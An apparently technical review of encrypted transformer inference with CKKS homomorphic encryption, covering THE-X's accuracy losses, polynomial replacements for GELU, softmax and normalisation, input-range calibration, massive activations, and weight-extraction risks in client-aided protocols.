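| Task and measure | Original score | Loss from ReLU | Loss from softmax formula | Loss from normalisation | Loss from encryption | Total loss |
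|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment, accuracy | 82.45 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| MRPC, paraphrase, accuracy | 70.10 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| STS-B, similarity, Pearson correlation | 72.83 | −0.06 | −1.30 | 5.81 | −0.01 | 4.44 |
| STS-B, similarity, Spearman correlation | 73.66 | 0.63 | −1.24 | 3.31 | −0.01 | 2.69 |
| QQP, duplicate questions, F1 | 80.28 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 1.10 | −0.05 | 1.95 |
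| MNLI, inference, matched accuracy | 69.75 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| QNLI, inference, accuracy | 78.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| RTE, inference, accuracy | 58.56 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Average of all 11 GLUE scores | | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.06 | 1.48 |
| CoNLL-2003, names, F1 | 83.57 | −0.12 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 0.00 | 1.90 |

Encryption itself costs almost nothing. The team suspects that even the remaining 0.06 points come from cutting texts short and not from CKKS errors.

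The STS-B task is largely why, on average, the softmax formula appears to cause almost no loss and normalisation appears to be the main problem. In this task the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the team reports two correlations. The softmax formula raised both by about 1.3 points, which cancels most of its losses elsewhere. On the other nine GLUE scores, it lowered results by 0.40 points on average, and normalisation lowered them by 0.30. The two STS-B correlations account for more than three quarters of the total loss from normalisation.

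STS-B may suffer most because the model must predict a number. Every error shifts a similarity rating, while a classifier can tolerate a good deal of error as long as the right label still has the highest score. The team offers a similar explanation. For the same reason, I would not expect a small loss on classification to stay small in text generation, where the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

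The original model is also weak, so it has less accuracy to lose. The unconverted BERT-tiny scores 58.56% on RTE, where guessing would score about 50%. It scores 70.10% on MRPC, and always answering "yes" would come close to that because about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. The team also chose the best of many training settings on the same development data that they report, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

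### Mask values and attention outputs

BERT pads short texts with filler tokens. The usual implementation keeps them from affecting the result by setting their scores to minus infinity, or a large negative number, before softmax, where the exponential turns them into zero. In the formula above, a score of −10,000 produces a cube of about −125 billion, which the server has to handle under encryption before the client can set it to zero.

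The team tried different mask values on the name-finding task. The value made no visible difference with exact softmax, but with the substitute, very negative values caused a large drop in F1. Values too close to zero also hurt, because the filler then affects the attention weights. The team recommends a value between −2 and −5, though their chart's caption gives −3 to −5. An upper limit of −2 makes sense because the cube reaches zero there.

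The factor in front may have been cubed without the ReLU applied to the terms of the sum, which would fit both the low training loss and this sensitivity to masks. If it had gone through the ReLU as well, every mask value below −2 would give exactly zero, and very negative masks would do no harm, at least without encryption.

The second failure concerns the attention outputs passed to normalisation. Most lie between −1 and 1, but the team saw a few as large as 10,000. The original normalisation can handle these outliers because it divides by the standard deviation. The substitute has a fixed scale, and because its training loss squares each error, a single error of that size outweighs millions of small ones.

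THE-X's remedy was weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each fine-tuning step and so keeps the outputs smaller. THE-X tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.5. Stronger decay helped on name finding but could hurt on the inference tasks. Weight decay also gives no guarantee for new texts. If a text produced an extreme value after deployment, the value would go through the substitute unnoticed, because the server cannot read encrypted values.

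### Training the substitutes separately

The team compared the two-stage workflow above with three others. One trained the softmax network along with the rest of the model during fine-tuning and distilled the normalisation afterwards. Another kept the softmax network fixed but trained the normalisation substitutes during fine-tuning, with no distillation. The last trained everything at once. All three scored lower than the two-stage version across the tasks. On STS-B, the model trained all at once learned essentially nothing, with a correlation of 0.4 on a scale of 100.

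In the two-stage workflow, the softmax network learns from exact softmax values, and each normalisation substitute learns from the original normalisation next to it while the rest of the model stays fixed. Joint training uses only whether the final answer is right, so the substitutes aren't trained to match the functions they replace, and their inputs keep changing as the other layers learn. The model also has to train without real normalisation from the start, which is difficult for Transformers.

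The team guesses that the parts form a "bi-level" problem, in which the best setting of one component depends on the finished training of another. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because the versions that trained normalisation jointly also dropped its distillation target. Losing that target may matter more than the order of training.

### What the client can learn about the weights

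The team stresses that all messages between client and server are encrypted, but this does not protect the weights from a client that decrypts intermediate values. Boemer and colleagues had already warned of this risk and called their client-aided method a "placeholder" for more secure versions. Hao and colleagues make the same risk their main security objection to THE-X.

In each THE-X block, the client sees the input to the feed-forward ReLU and the cubes of the attention scores. It can recover every score by taking the real cube root. In the first block the client also knows the input, because it looked up the embeddings itself, so each score gives it an equation in the query and key weights. After the last ReLU, the server only multiplies by weights it knows and adds, so each answer gives the client linear equations for the combined effect of the remaining layers.

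A client can learn the model's weights faster by returning values of its own choice instead of the true ReLU outputs. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) shows that without further protection, such a client recovers the weights of a linear layer exactly. In Safhire, the system the paper presents, the server therefore shuffles the values before sending them. ReLU treats each value separately, so the server can restore the order afterwards.

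Two attacks published in 2026 suggest that shuffling is not enough. In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) attacked a small image network with 21 linear layers and recovered the exact values in every layer, though not their order, with 5,712 queries in total. Encryption noise did not stop the attack, because the noise has to be small enough for the client to decrypt correctly, and rounding then removes it. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked shuffled versions of two small text generators, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. With about one dollar's worth of queries, they obtained close approximations of the weights, in a different order that still computes the same results.

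### Round trips, speed and larger models

Each block takes two round trips to the client, one for the ReLU in the softmax formula and one for the feed-forward layer. BERT-tiny, with two blocks, therefore takes four round trips, and a 12-block model such as BERT-base takes 24. *Efficient Pruning for Machine Learning Under Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes having to keep the client online as the main drawback of such protocols.

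The amount of data is probably a bigger problem than the number of trips. Boemer and colleagues' software puts the same matrix entry from many inputs into one ciphertext, which avoids rotations but uses one ciphertext per entry. If THE-X kept this layout, the 128 × 512 values of one feed-forward ReLU in BERT-tiny would take 65,536 ciphertexts in each direction, whether the client had one text or several thousand.

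*THE-X* reports no run times or traffic measurements. The only figures I know of come from *Primer* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2023), which presents a competing system. It reports 4,700 seconds (78 minutes) for THE-X on BERT-base and 440 seconds for its own hybrid of HE and MPC, 40 of them after the client submits its text. It also reports 77.3% accuracy on MNLI for THE-X, against 85.1% for a version that computes the functions accurately with a different cryptographic method. *Primer* describes THE-X as using only FHE, which leaves out the client's part, so its version of THE-X may differ from the original.

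If the accuracy figure is roughly right, the accuracy loss on MNLI grew from between one and two points with two blocks to almost eight with twelve. Accumulating errors from the normalisation substitute would produce this pattern, though the softmax formula could also be responsible. The THE-X team tested only BERT-tiny, so their average loss of 1.48 points is weak evidence about larger models.

Removing the client from the computation has its own drawbacks. Rovida and Leporati's server-only BERT-tiny reached 79.0% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 83.7% for the unencrypted original. Their precomputed normalisation caused about half of the loss. A run on a laptop processor needed about 18 gigabytes of memory and took minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

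*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) describes how most later systems replace GELU with low-degree polynomials near zero. These systems either approximate softmax and normalisation with polynomials too or compute them under MPC. Fan and colleagues' encrypted Llama-3-8B is fully non-interactive.

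## Finding and shrinking the input range of each nonlinear function

A polynomial that replaces a nonlinear function approximates it only on the interval it was fitted on. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (Woo, Ryu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a degree-14 polynomial that approximates ReLU to within about 0.01 on [−1, 1] but is off by about 4,090 at x = 1.5, where ReLU is 1.5.

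Outside the interval, the highest powers take over. If a polynomial of degree n has a largest error E on [−B, B], its error at a point r times as far out as B is roughly

E · ½ (r + √(r² − 1))ⁿ.

For the example above, this gives about 3,600, which is close to the true figure. Because the degree is in the exponent, a high-degree polynomial that is accurate inside the interval fails faster outside it. With degree 112 and an error of 0.01 inside the interval, an input 1% too large produces an error of about 37,000. The server cannot see the bad value, so it passes it on to every later layer. Whoever converts the model therefore has to choose the interval before the polynomial.

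### How the interval determines the degree

ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, and Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that the best polynomial of degree n misses |x| on [−1, 1] by about 0.28/n. The error for ReLU is half of that, 0.14/n. For other intervals, Woo and colleagues use the fact that stretching ReLU's input by a factor stretches its output by the same factor. If p is the best polynomial on [−1, 1], then B · p(x/B) is the best one of the same degree on [−B, B], and its error is exactly B times as large. The degree needed for a given error is therefore

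n ≈ 0.14 · B / error.

| Interval | Degree for an error of 0.01 | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| [−8, 8] | 112 | 7 |
| [−16, 16] | 224 | 8 |
| [−32, 32] | 448 | 9 |
| [−64, 64] | 896 | 10 |

Doubling the interval doubles the polynomial degree needed for the same error and uses one more level. Widening the interval from 8 to 64 also takes nearly three times as many ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications, since their number grows with the square root of the degree. Keeping the degree at 112 on the wider interval would raise the error to 0.08.

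ReLU is especially hard to approximate with a polynomial because of its corner at zero. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, explain that as the degree rises, the error falls faster for smoother functions. For SiLU and GELU, which are smooth everywhere, each extra degree shrinks the error by a constant factor that depends on the interval. By their formula, making the error ten times smaller for SiLU takes about six more degrees on [−8, 8] and about 47 more on [−64, 64]. For ReLU, it takes ten times the degree on either interval.

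Smooth functions need polynomials of much lower degree than ReLU does. Fan and colleagues approximate SiLU to within 2⁻¹² with polynomials whose average degree over Llama's 32 layers is 64, while ReLU would need a degree of about 570 even on [−1, 1]. Replacing GELU with ReLU, as THE-X does, would therefore be counterproductive for a server working alone. But the advantage of smooth functions shrinks on very wide intervals, because GELU's bend takes up so little of the interval that it resembles ReLU's corner.

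A server can also clip large inputs before evaluating the polynomial. The cubic x − (4/27)x³ is close to x near zero and stays between −1 and 1 for inputs up to about 2.6 in size. Stretched copies of this cubic, applied from widest to narrowest, shrink a wide range to a narrow one. *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (2024) notes that the number of operations grows only with the logarithm of the range. Each cubic uses two levels, so extending the range from 8 to 64 takes three cubics and six more levels. Raising the polynomial's degree instead uses only three more levels but needs far more multiplications.

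Clipping is most useful for functions that flatten out, such as the sigmoid. For ReLU or GELU, an input of 60 clipped to 8 gives about 8, which is badly wrong but stays bounded. Woo and colleagues accept this error and look for the interval that minimizes overall mean squared error. A narrower interval improves accuracy for the many small inputs but reduces it for the few that the server clips.

### Measuring the ranges on sample text

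A trained model's weights do not directly give the input ranges of its nonlinear functions. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes these ranges as unknown in advance and often in the hundreds for image networks. The usual method is calibration, which runs sample text through the unencrypted model and records the inputs to each function.

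In Themis, their encrypted Llama-3-8B, Fan and colleagues record the extreme inputs to each nonlinear function in each layer and multiply them by 1.2. SiLU gets an interval symmetric around zero, and the inverse square root in RMSNorm gets a positive one. They calibrate after making all changes to the model's weights, so they measure the same model that the server runs.

The margin adds computation. In the ReLU example, widening [−8, 8] by a factor of 1.2 raises the polynomial degree from 112 to about 134, above the maximum of 127 for seven levels. Kern and colleagues mention designers who double the measured range, which doubles the degree for ReLU.

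Fan and colleagues also checked whether the ranges depend on the sample text by comparing WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, with C4, a large collection of web pages. For each function and layer, they found the magnitude that 99% of the inputs stay below on each dataset, then divided the C4 value by the WikiText-2 value. The median ratio was 1.0, though some positions deviated, and they caution that this does not guarantee that every input will stay in range.

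This is reassuring about typical values but not about the extremes, which can break the computation. A 128-token prompt sends about 59 million values through SiLU in Llama-3-8B, so about 587,000 of them lie above the 99th percentile. Two collections of text could match at that percentile and still have very different maxima. Both corpora are also mostly ordinary prose, so prompts full of source code or rare scripts might behave differently.

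Park and colleagues leave a wider margin. The largest SiLU input they measured after the changes described below was 10.8, and their polynomials cover [−16, 16], or [−24, 24] for the few positions in the feed-forward layer that tend to produce outliers. The server can simultaneously evaluate a different polynomial in each slot by multiplying by a vector of coefficients instead of a single number. Kern and colleagues do this for every neuron, which on one benchmark reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7 compared with using one polynomial per layer.

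Park and colleagues use the measured ranges without a margin for bootstrapping. They divide each slot by its recorded maximum β before bootstrapping and multiply by β afterwards, which loses log₂ β bits of precision. An input of 1.5β loses a little over one bit more. Out-of-range inputs cause much larger errors in polynomial approximations. By the rule above, a SiLU polynomial of degree 64 with an error of 2⁻¹² inside its interval would be off by roughly 1 at an input 1% past the end of the interval, and by roughly 70,000 at 5%.

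### Where the outliers in large models come from

In an unmodified Llama, Park and colleagues measured inputs of up to 39 for softmax, 23 for SiLU and 2,244 for RMSNorm. A single entry of 2,244 among a token's 4,096 numbers adds about 1,229 to their mean square, so the inverse square root would have to cover a very wide interval. Scaling such a value down for bootstrapping would lose 11 bits of precision. The THE-X team had found similar outliers in BERT-tiny's attention outputs.

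Researchers call these values massive activations. They occur for only a few tokens, in a few of each token's 4,096 positions, or channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward layer of the second block adds the huge values, and the feed-forward layer of the 31st block cancels them by adding nearly equal values with the opposite sign. The values persist from one block to the other because each layer adds its output to its input, and the layers between those blocks add far smaller numbers to those channels.

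The feed-forward layer can produce such values because it multiplies two expanded copies of the token, one of which first passes through SiLU. For the affected tokens, SiLU leaves that copy almost unchanged, so the output grows with the square of the input. The weights make this growth extreme along one direction, which all the affected channels share, so a token whose vector points that way produces extreme values in all of them at once.

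The first token of a text almost always produces massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same fixed matrix to it whatever the text, and that matrix turns it towards the critical direction. When Sun and colleagues placed each item in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary in first position, 99.77% produced massive activations. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves.

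*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the outliers emerge suddenly, within a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trigger differently, attributing the outliers to one channel in the input to that feed-forward layer and finding that they appear once the channel's value passes a threshold.

Massive activations are harmless in ordinary arithmetic because RMSNorm scales them down before the next layer uses them. Normalisation also makes the affected tokens almost identical to one another, and many attention heads attend to them by default. These tokens are called attention sinks because they receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning.

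### A public prefix and rotated weights

Park and colleagues adapted two techniques from work on making unencrypted models more efficient, and neither requires retraining.

The first is to start every prompt with a short, fixed prefix of the tokens that trigger the outliers. The outliers appear when the model first processes these tokens. The prefix does not depend on the user's text, so the server can treat it like the public part of a prompt and process it once for all users. The private tokens attend to an existing sink, and the extreme values stay in the public part. The largest RMSNorm input fell from 2,244 to 7.65 and the largest SiLU input from 23.0 to 10.8. The largest softmax input fell only from 39.2 to 32.8, possibly because the private tokens still score highly against the sinks in the prefix.

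The second technique, from QuaRot, spreads large coordinates over many channels. An orthogonal matrix R rotates a vector without changing its length, and multiplying by its transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. If the hidden values X become XR and the next weight matrix W becomes RᵀW, their product is still XW. The model's owner computes RᵀW once, in advance, so the server does no extra computation on encrypted data.

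With a suitable 4×4 rotation, the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a single entry of 2,244 can become 4,096 entries of about 35. The mean square stays the same, so rotation does nothing for the inverse square root in RMSNorm, and SiLU receives the same inputs as before because the weights have already undone the rotation. What it reduces is the range of the hidden values that the server has to store and bootstrap. The largest outputs that Park and colleagues measured show how the techniques complement each other:

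| Largest output of | Original | With prefix | With rotation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last feed-forward matrix | 310.56 | 12.14 | 14.86 | 1.92 |
| Attention output projection | 10.12 | 9.91 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Value projection | 5.89 | 5.88 | 4.60 | 4.74 |

The rotation works well in Llama because RMSNorm scales a vector using only its length, which rotations preserve. BERT's layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which most rotations change.

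Training can also shrink the ranges. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) added a training phase that does this before replacing the nonlinear functions with polynomials. Perplexity rose from 16.89 to 18.91 in a 12-layer model, but the polynomials caused 1.76 points of that increase and the range training only 0.26. Someone training a new model could avoid most of the problem. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalising each layer's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity fell slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

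### When an input still falls outside

The best measurements of out-of-range failures come from small classifiers. Kern and colleagues set the intervals of a handwritten-digit network using MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and then tested it on digits from another set, USPS. Of the unmodified USPS images, 5.18% pushed at least one value out of range. Searching for small rotations, shifts and noise that would cause a failure raised this to 12.3%. An image classifier calibrated on the CIFAR-10 collection had no failures on a fresh test set, but 46.7% of the images failed after a similar search. The failure rates after searching show how close ordinary inputs are to failure, not how often an honest user would encounter one.

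CKKS raises no error when a value is out of range, so a small overshoot may make the answer a little worse without anyone noticing. A larger one makes the polynomial's output so big that the numbers inside the ciphertext wrap around at the modulus. Each coefficient of the encoded polynomial depends on every slot, so one bad value can then corrupt all 32,768 slots. In a system like NEXUS, which packs many texts together, one text could corrupt the results for the others. The client finds out only after decrypting, when the result is meaningless or fails to decode. When Kern and colleagues ran some of their out-of-range digits under encryption, every one produced arithmetic errors.

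A margin makes such failures rarer but cannot rule them out. Kern and colleagues rule them out with a neural-network verifier, a program that computes bounds on every neuron that hold for all permitted inputs. They work layer by layer and include the approximation errors of earlier layers. Their certified networks had no failures in any test, but the guaranteed intervals are wider than the measured ones and require polynomials of higher degree. The larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy dropped from 77.28% to 65.20% with polynomials of degree 119, and recovered to 75.13% with degree 247.

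Their largest networks have about 10,000 neurons, and they expect looser bounds in deeper ones. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 SiLU inputs per token in each layer, so certified intervals for it may be too wide to use. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report how often real prompts leave their intervals. Fan and colleagues ran their polynomials unencrypted on eight excerpts of 128 tokens, and perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79, so probably none of the eight failed badly. Even if none did, the failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

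The model's owner can get a better estimate of the failure rate by running new prompts through the unencrypted model, with the polynomials in place, and counting those in which any value leaves its interval. If none of about 3,000 prompts fails, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the prompts resemble what users will send.

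## Replacing the activation function and layer normalisation

Once the intervals are known, the model's owner chooses a formula for each nonlinear function. The activation function (GELU in BERT, SiLU in Llama) is difficult because it has many inputs. A BERT-base block applies GELU to 393,216 numbers, which fill twelve ciphertexts, so the server performs every multiplication in the formula twelve times. Normalisation needs only one inverse square root per token, 128 in all, but approximating it can use up almost all of a ciphertext's levels.

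### One polynomial over the whole interval

The simplest replacement for an activation function is a single polynomial. The Remez algorithm finds the minimax polynomial. For degree d, it picks d + 2 points and solves for the polynomial whose errors at those points are equal in size and alternate in sign. It then moves the points to where the error is now largest, and repeats until they stop moving.

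Chebyshev polynomials give nearly as good a result with less work. T₀ is 1, T₁ is x, and the rest follow from Tₙ₊₁ = 2x·Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁. All of them stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, so a sum of them involves no huge terms that have to cancel. Expanding the sum in plain powers is riskier because the leading coefficient of T₅₉ is 2⁵⁸, which would multiply the CKKS error in x⁵⁹. *High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts* (2023) uses a Chebyshev sum of degree 59 for GELU in an image network.

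For BERT-base, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, start from a common approximation of GELU:

GELU(x) ≈ ½x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

They replace only the tanh part, with a Remez polynomial of degree 23 on the interval from −20 to 10. The whole activation then uses seven levels. The factor ½x multiplies any error in the tanh part, making it ten times larger at x = −20. By a standard bound from the Chebyshev series, the largest error of such a polynomial is roughly 0.01 or more, because tanh rises from −1 to 1 within a few units of an interval 30 units wide. GELU could therefore be off by 0.1 near −20, where it should be zero. Such errors seem to have little effect on BERT's encrypted accuracy, which was within 0.2 points of the original on three classification tasks without retraining.

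Fan and colleagues measured how much error Llama-3-8B tolerates by adding increasing random noise to the outputs of its nonlinear functions until perplexity rose by 0.001. SiLU's output could be off by 0.02, about 80 times their starting tolerance of 2⁻¹². Refitting the polynomials to the looser tolerance cut SiLU's average degree from 64 to 23 and its average depth from 6.2 levels to 4.8. Without encryption, the polynomials gave practically the same perplexity at either tolerance. The feed-forward layer's time fell only from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds, because its matrix products take most of the time.

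### Grouping powers to save multiplications

Computing x², x³ and so on up to x¹⁵ one at a time takes 14 ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications. The server can do better by splitting a degree-15 polynomial into four cubic ones, A, B, C and D:

p(x) = A + x⁴·B + x⁸·(C + x⁴·D)

A is c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³, and the other three cubics have the same form with the later coefficients. The server computes x², x³, x⁴ and x⁸ with four ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications. All four cubics reuse these powers, and the only other multiplications they need are by known coefficients. Joining the cubics takes three more ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications, for a total of seven.

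Splitting a degree-63 polynomial into eight groups of eight terms reduces the number of multiplications from 62 to 16. In general, a degree-d polynomial split into groups of about √d terms needs about √d multiplications to compute the small powers and another √d to join the groups. Multiplying by the coefficients can add a level to the chain. The server can avoid this by applying the coefficients earlier, which takes a few more multiplications.

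Moon and colleagues evaluate both of their GELU polynomials this way. Feeding the polynomial of degree 31 into the one of degree 27 gives a polynomial of degree 837. A general polynomial of that degree would also take ten levels but would need roughly 58 multiplications, compared with about 23 for the pair. Only some polynomials can be split like this, so the pair is less accurate than the best polynomial of degree 837.

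### Joining pieces with an encrypted comparison

GELU is almost zero below −4 and almost equal to x above 3, so a few simple formulas can approximate it if the server can determine which one applies. NEXUS, by Zhang and colleagues, uses zero up to −4, a cubic from −4 to −1.95, a polynomial of degree 6 from −1.95 to 3, and x above 3.

The server cannot read an encrypted input, so it cannot tell which piece applies. Instead, it computes every piece, multiplies each by an encrypted weight that should be 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others, and adds the results. It computes the weights using the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. For example, the sign of x + 4 shows whether x is above −4. NEXUS needs three such comparisons for every input.

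Applying a low-degree polynomial repeatedly approximates the sign function closely, which no single polynomial of reasonable degree does. Between −1 and 1, the polynomial f(x) = (3x − x³)/2 keeps −1, 0 and 1 fixed and moves other negative values towards −1 and other positive values towards 1. Starting from 0.1, repeated application gives 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966 and 0.998. Each application uses two levels, so taking 0.1 to 0.998 uses 16.

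Near zero, each step only multiplies the input by 1.5, so an input of one millionth would take more than 30 steps. Faster designs start with a polynomial that is steeper at zero and finish with one that is flatter near 1. NEXUS uses two polynomials of degree 9 and applies each twice. This also takes 16 levels by the usual count, although the published breakdown of NEXUS lists only 14 for all of GELU.

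Zhang and colleagues state that their sign function separates inputs as small as 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, from zero, but four polynomials of degree 9 cannot do that. Their composition has degree 6,561, and a polynomial of that degree that stays between −1 and 1 has a slope of at most 6,561 at zero. It would map 2⁻²⁰ to less than 0.01 instead of 1. The comparisons are therefore imprecise near the breakpoints, but this does little harm. At −1.95, the cubic and the degree-6 polynomial both give about −0.05, and the weights always add up to 1, so any mixture of the two is about right.

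Leftover weights can cause larger errors far from the breakpoints. Zhang and colleagues point out in *MOAI* that a weight that should be zero is only close to zero, and the polynomial it multiplies may be enormous. They measured GELU inputs from −20 to 10 in BERT-base, whereas the NEXUS experiments found all inputs between −8 and 8, perhaps because the two groups used different fine-tuned copies. The sixth power of −20 is 64 million, about 244 times that of −8, so even a tiny leftover weight can produce a large error where the correct answer is zero. Shrinking the leftover weights requires a more precise sign function and more levels.

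Encrypted comparison therefore makes little sense for a smooth function such as GELU. It is more useful for ReLU, which equals ½x · (1 + sign(x)) and has a corner that a single polynomial approximates poorly. *THE-X* instead has the client compute ReLU.

### A quadratic with retraining

The shallowest substitute is a quadratic. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* gives the one that MPCFormer uses:

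GELU(x) ≈ 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

This is the same as (x + 1)²/8 + 3/8, so it takes one squaring and one level if the model's owner builds the factor of 1/8 into the next weight matrix. It is a poor approximation. At 0 it gives 0.5 instead of 0, and at −4 it gives 1.5 instead of almost 0. The model has to be fine-tuned with the quadratic in place. Because this changes the model, the owner has to check its accuracy again for each task.

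Retraining also doesn't remove the need to control the range of the inputs. At −20 the quadratic returns 45.5, so an outlier that GELU would have mapped to almost zero reaches the next layers with more than twice its original magnitude.

*Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* takes a milder approach. It trains the model only to narrow the input range, and replaces GELU with an ordinary Remez polynomial. The designers of the image network with the degree-59 polynomial added a training penalty that pushes each layer's outputs towards a normal distribution.

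### Computing the activation during bootstrapping

In all these methods, evaluating the activation takes much less time than the bootstrapping needed to restore the levels it uses. In *FastFFN*, a poster from the MOAI group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues timed GELU together with one bootstrap on 32,768 values. Existing CKKS methods took 228 to 278 seconds, of which evaluating the polynomial took only 8 to 16 seconds.

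Their alternative is functional bootstrapping, which replaces the sine wave of an ordinary bootstrap with another periodic function, chosen so that the result is GELU of the message instead of the message itself. One polynomial then both refreshes the ciphertext and applies the activation. The whole process uses 13 levels and a modulus of under 700 bits, compared with 1,743 bits in MOAI. It took 76.6 seconds on 32,768 values, 3.0 to 3.6 times faster than the other CKKS methods on the same values. PEGASUS, which uses encrypted lookup tables, is equally accurate but took 749 milliseconds per value, compared with 2.3 for functional bootstrapping.

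*LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this activation with a fast algorithm for the matrix products. It ran BERT-base's feed-forward block in 53.4 seconds, against 5,378 for NEXUS in the same environment. Most of this hundredfold gain comes from how the two systems lay out the matrices. NEXUS takes the same time for one text as for 32, so with a full batch it takes 168 seconds per text, and LEAF is only 3.1 times as fast. The new activation gives about the same speedup in the separate GELU test.

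This split is only a rough estimate, because no published source breaks the 53.4 seconds down into activation and matrix products. The GELU test can't be used to work out the breakdown, because it must have used a different set-up from the 53.4-second measurement. At the test's speed, the twelve ciphertexts of GELU values that a block needs would take 919 seconds.

LEAF suits a user who is waiting for a single answer. MOAI is more efficient for bulk work. It takes 3,138 seconds for the same block but handles 256 texts at once, or about 12 seconds per text.

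| Replacement for GELU | Levels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 23 inside the tanh formula (MOAI) | 7 | Errors grow with the size of the input |
| Degree 31 followed by degree 27 (THOR) | 10 | Uses most of a 13-level budget |
| Four pieces and three comparisons (NEXUS) | 14 as published | Large errors outside −8 to 8 |
| Quadratic (MPCFormer) | 1 | Needs retraining and enlarges outliers |
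| Functional bootstrap (LEAF) | 13, including the refresh | Slower per text than a full MOAI batch |

### The inverse square root in normalisation

For a token with d numbers x₁ to x_d, layer normalisation computes

μ = (1/d) Σ xⱼ,  σ² = (1/d) Σ (xⱼ − μ)²,  yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) · (1/√σ²) + βᵢ

and Llama's RMSNorm computes

r = (1/d) Σ xⱼ²,  yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ · (1/√r).

Layer normalisation uses only addition and multiplication, except for the inverse square root, 1/√σ² or 1/√r. This is hard to approximate with a polynomial because it grows without limit as its input approaches zero, which no polynomial does. If the inputs lie between a and b, the polynomial degree needed for a given relative error grows with the square root of b/a. A token whose variance is a quarter of the next smallest would therefore double the required degree.

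Fan and colleagues use a minimax polynomial for each layer, with an average degree of 251 for the first RMSNorm in a block and 214 for the second. These polynomials take about 0.01 seconds per layer, compared with 0.36 for SiLU at degree 64, because RMSNorm evaluates them on one value per token. Allowing 40 times more error lowered the degrees by less than 2%. The drop is usually larger for smooth functions, so something other than the error tolerance may have determined these degrees.

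Most of the time spent on normalisation thus goes to restoring the levels it uses. Layer normalisation uses 20 levels in MOAI, so MOAI bootstraps before and after each one. These four bootstraps per block account for 104 of MOAI's 141 seconds per text. The two normalisations themselves take 0.1 seconds.

### Newton and Goldschmidt iterations

Instead of using one high-degree polynomial, the server can start from a guess and improve it. Newton's method for y = 1/√x repeats

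y_new = y · (3 − x·y²) / 2,

which needs three ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications and two levels per step. For x = 0.5, the right answer is 1.41421. The first column of results below starts from the constant 1. The second starts from the line 2.207 − 1.333x, which is close to the best straight line for inputs between 0.25 and 1.

| Step | Starting from 1 | Starting from the line |
|---|---|---|
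| Guess | 1 | 1.540 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.397 |
| 2 | 1.3867 | 1.4139 |
| 3 | 1.4134 | 1.4142 |
| 4 | 1.4142 | |

In the first step, starting from 1, x·y² is 0.5, so the new value is 1 × 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. Each step roughly squares the relative error once the value is close to the answer. The line saves one step, or two levels, but takes one level to compute.

The starting guess also determines whether the method works at all. For x = 4, the answer is 0.5, but a guess of 1 gives −0.5 after one step. The method stays at this negative root, so every number in the token comes out with the wrong sign. For x = 8, the same guess gives −2.5, then 58.75, then about −811,000. The method reliably converges to the positive root only if x·y² starts below 3. A guess far below the answer meets this condition but converges slowly, because each early step only multiplies it by about 1.5. For x = 0.0001, where the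 answer is 100, starting from 1 takes 14 steps and 28 levels.

Goldschmidt's method updates several quantities together. To approximate the reciprocal 1/x, it sets e = 1 − x and multiplies (1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴) and so on. For x = 0.8, e is 0.2 and three factors give 1.2 × 1.04 × 1.0016 = 1.249997, close to the exact 1.25. With ten factors, the relative error is e¹⁰²⁴, which is about 0.003% for x = 0.01 but 36% for x = 0.001. This explains why Zhang and colleagues saw errors rise steeply near zero and needed at least ten iterations for the division in softmax. The inverse-square-root version takes two levels per step, as Newton's method does. Unlike Newton's method, it doesn't reuse the original x, so CKKS errors from earlier steps remain. Moon and colleagues speed it up by changing a coefficient at each step.

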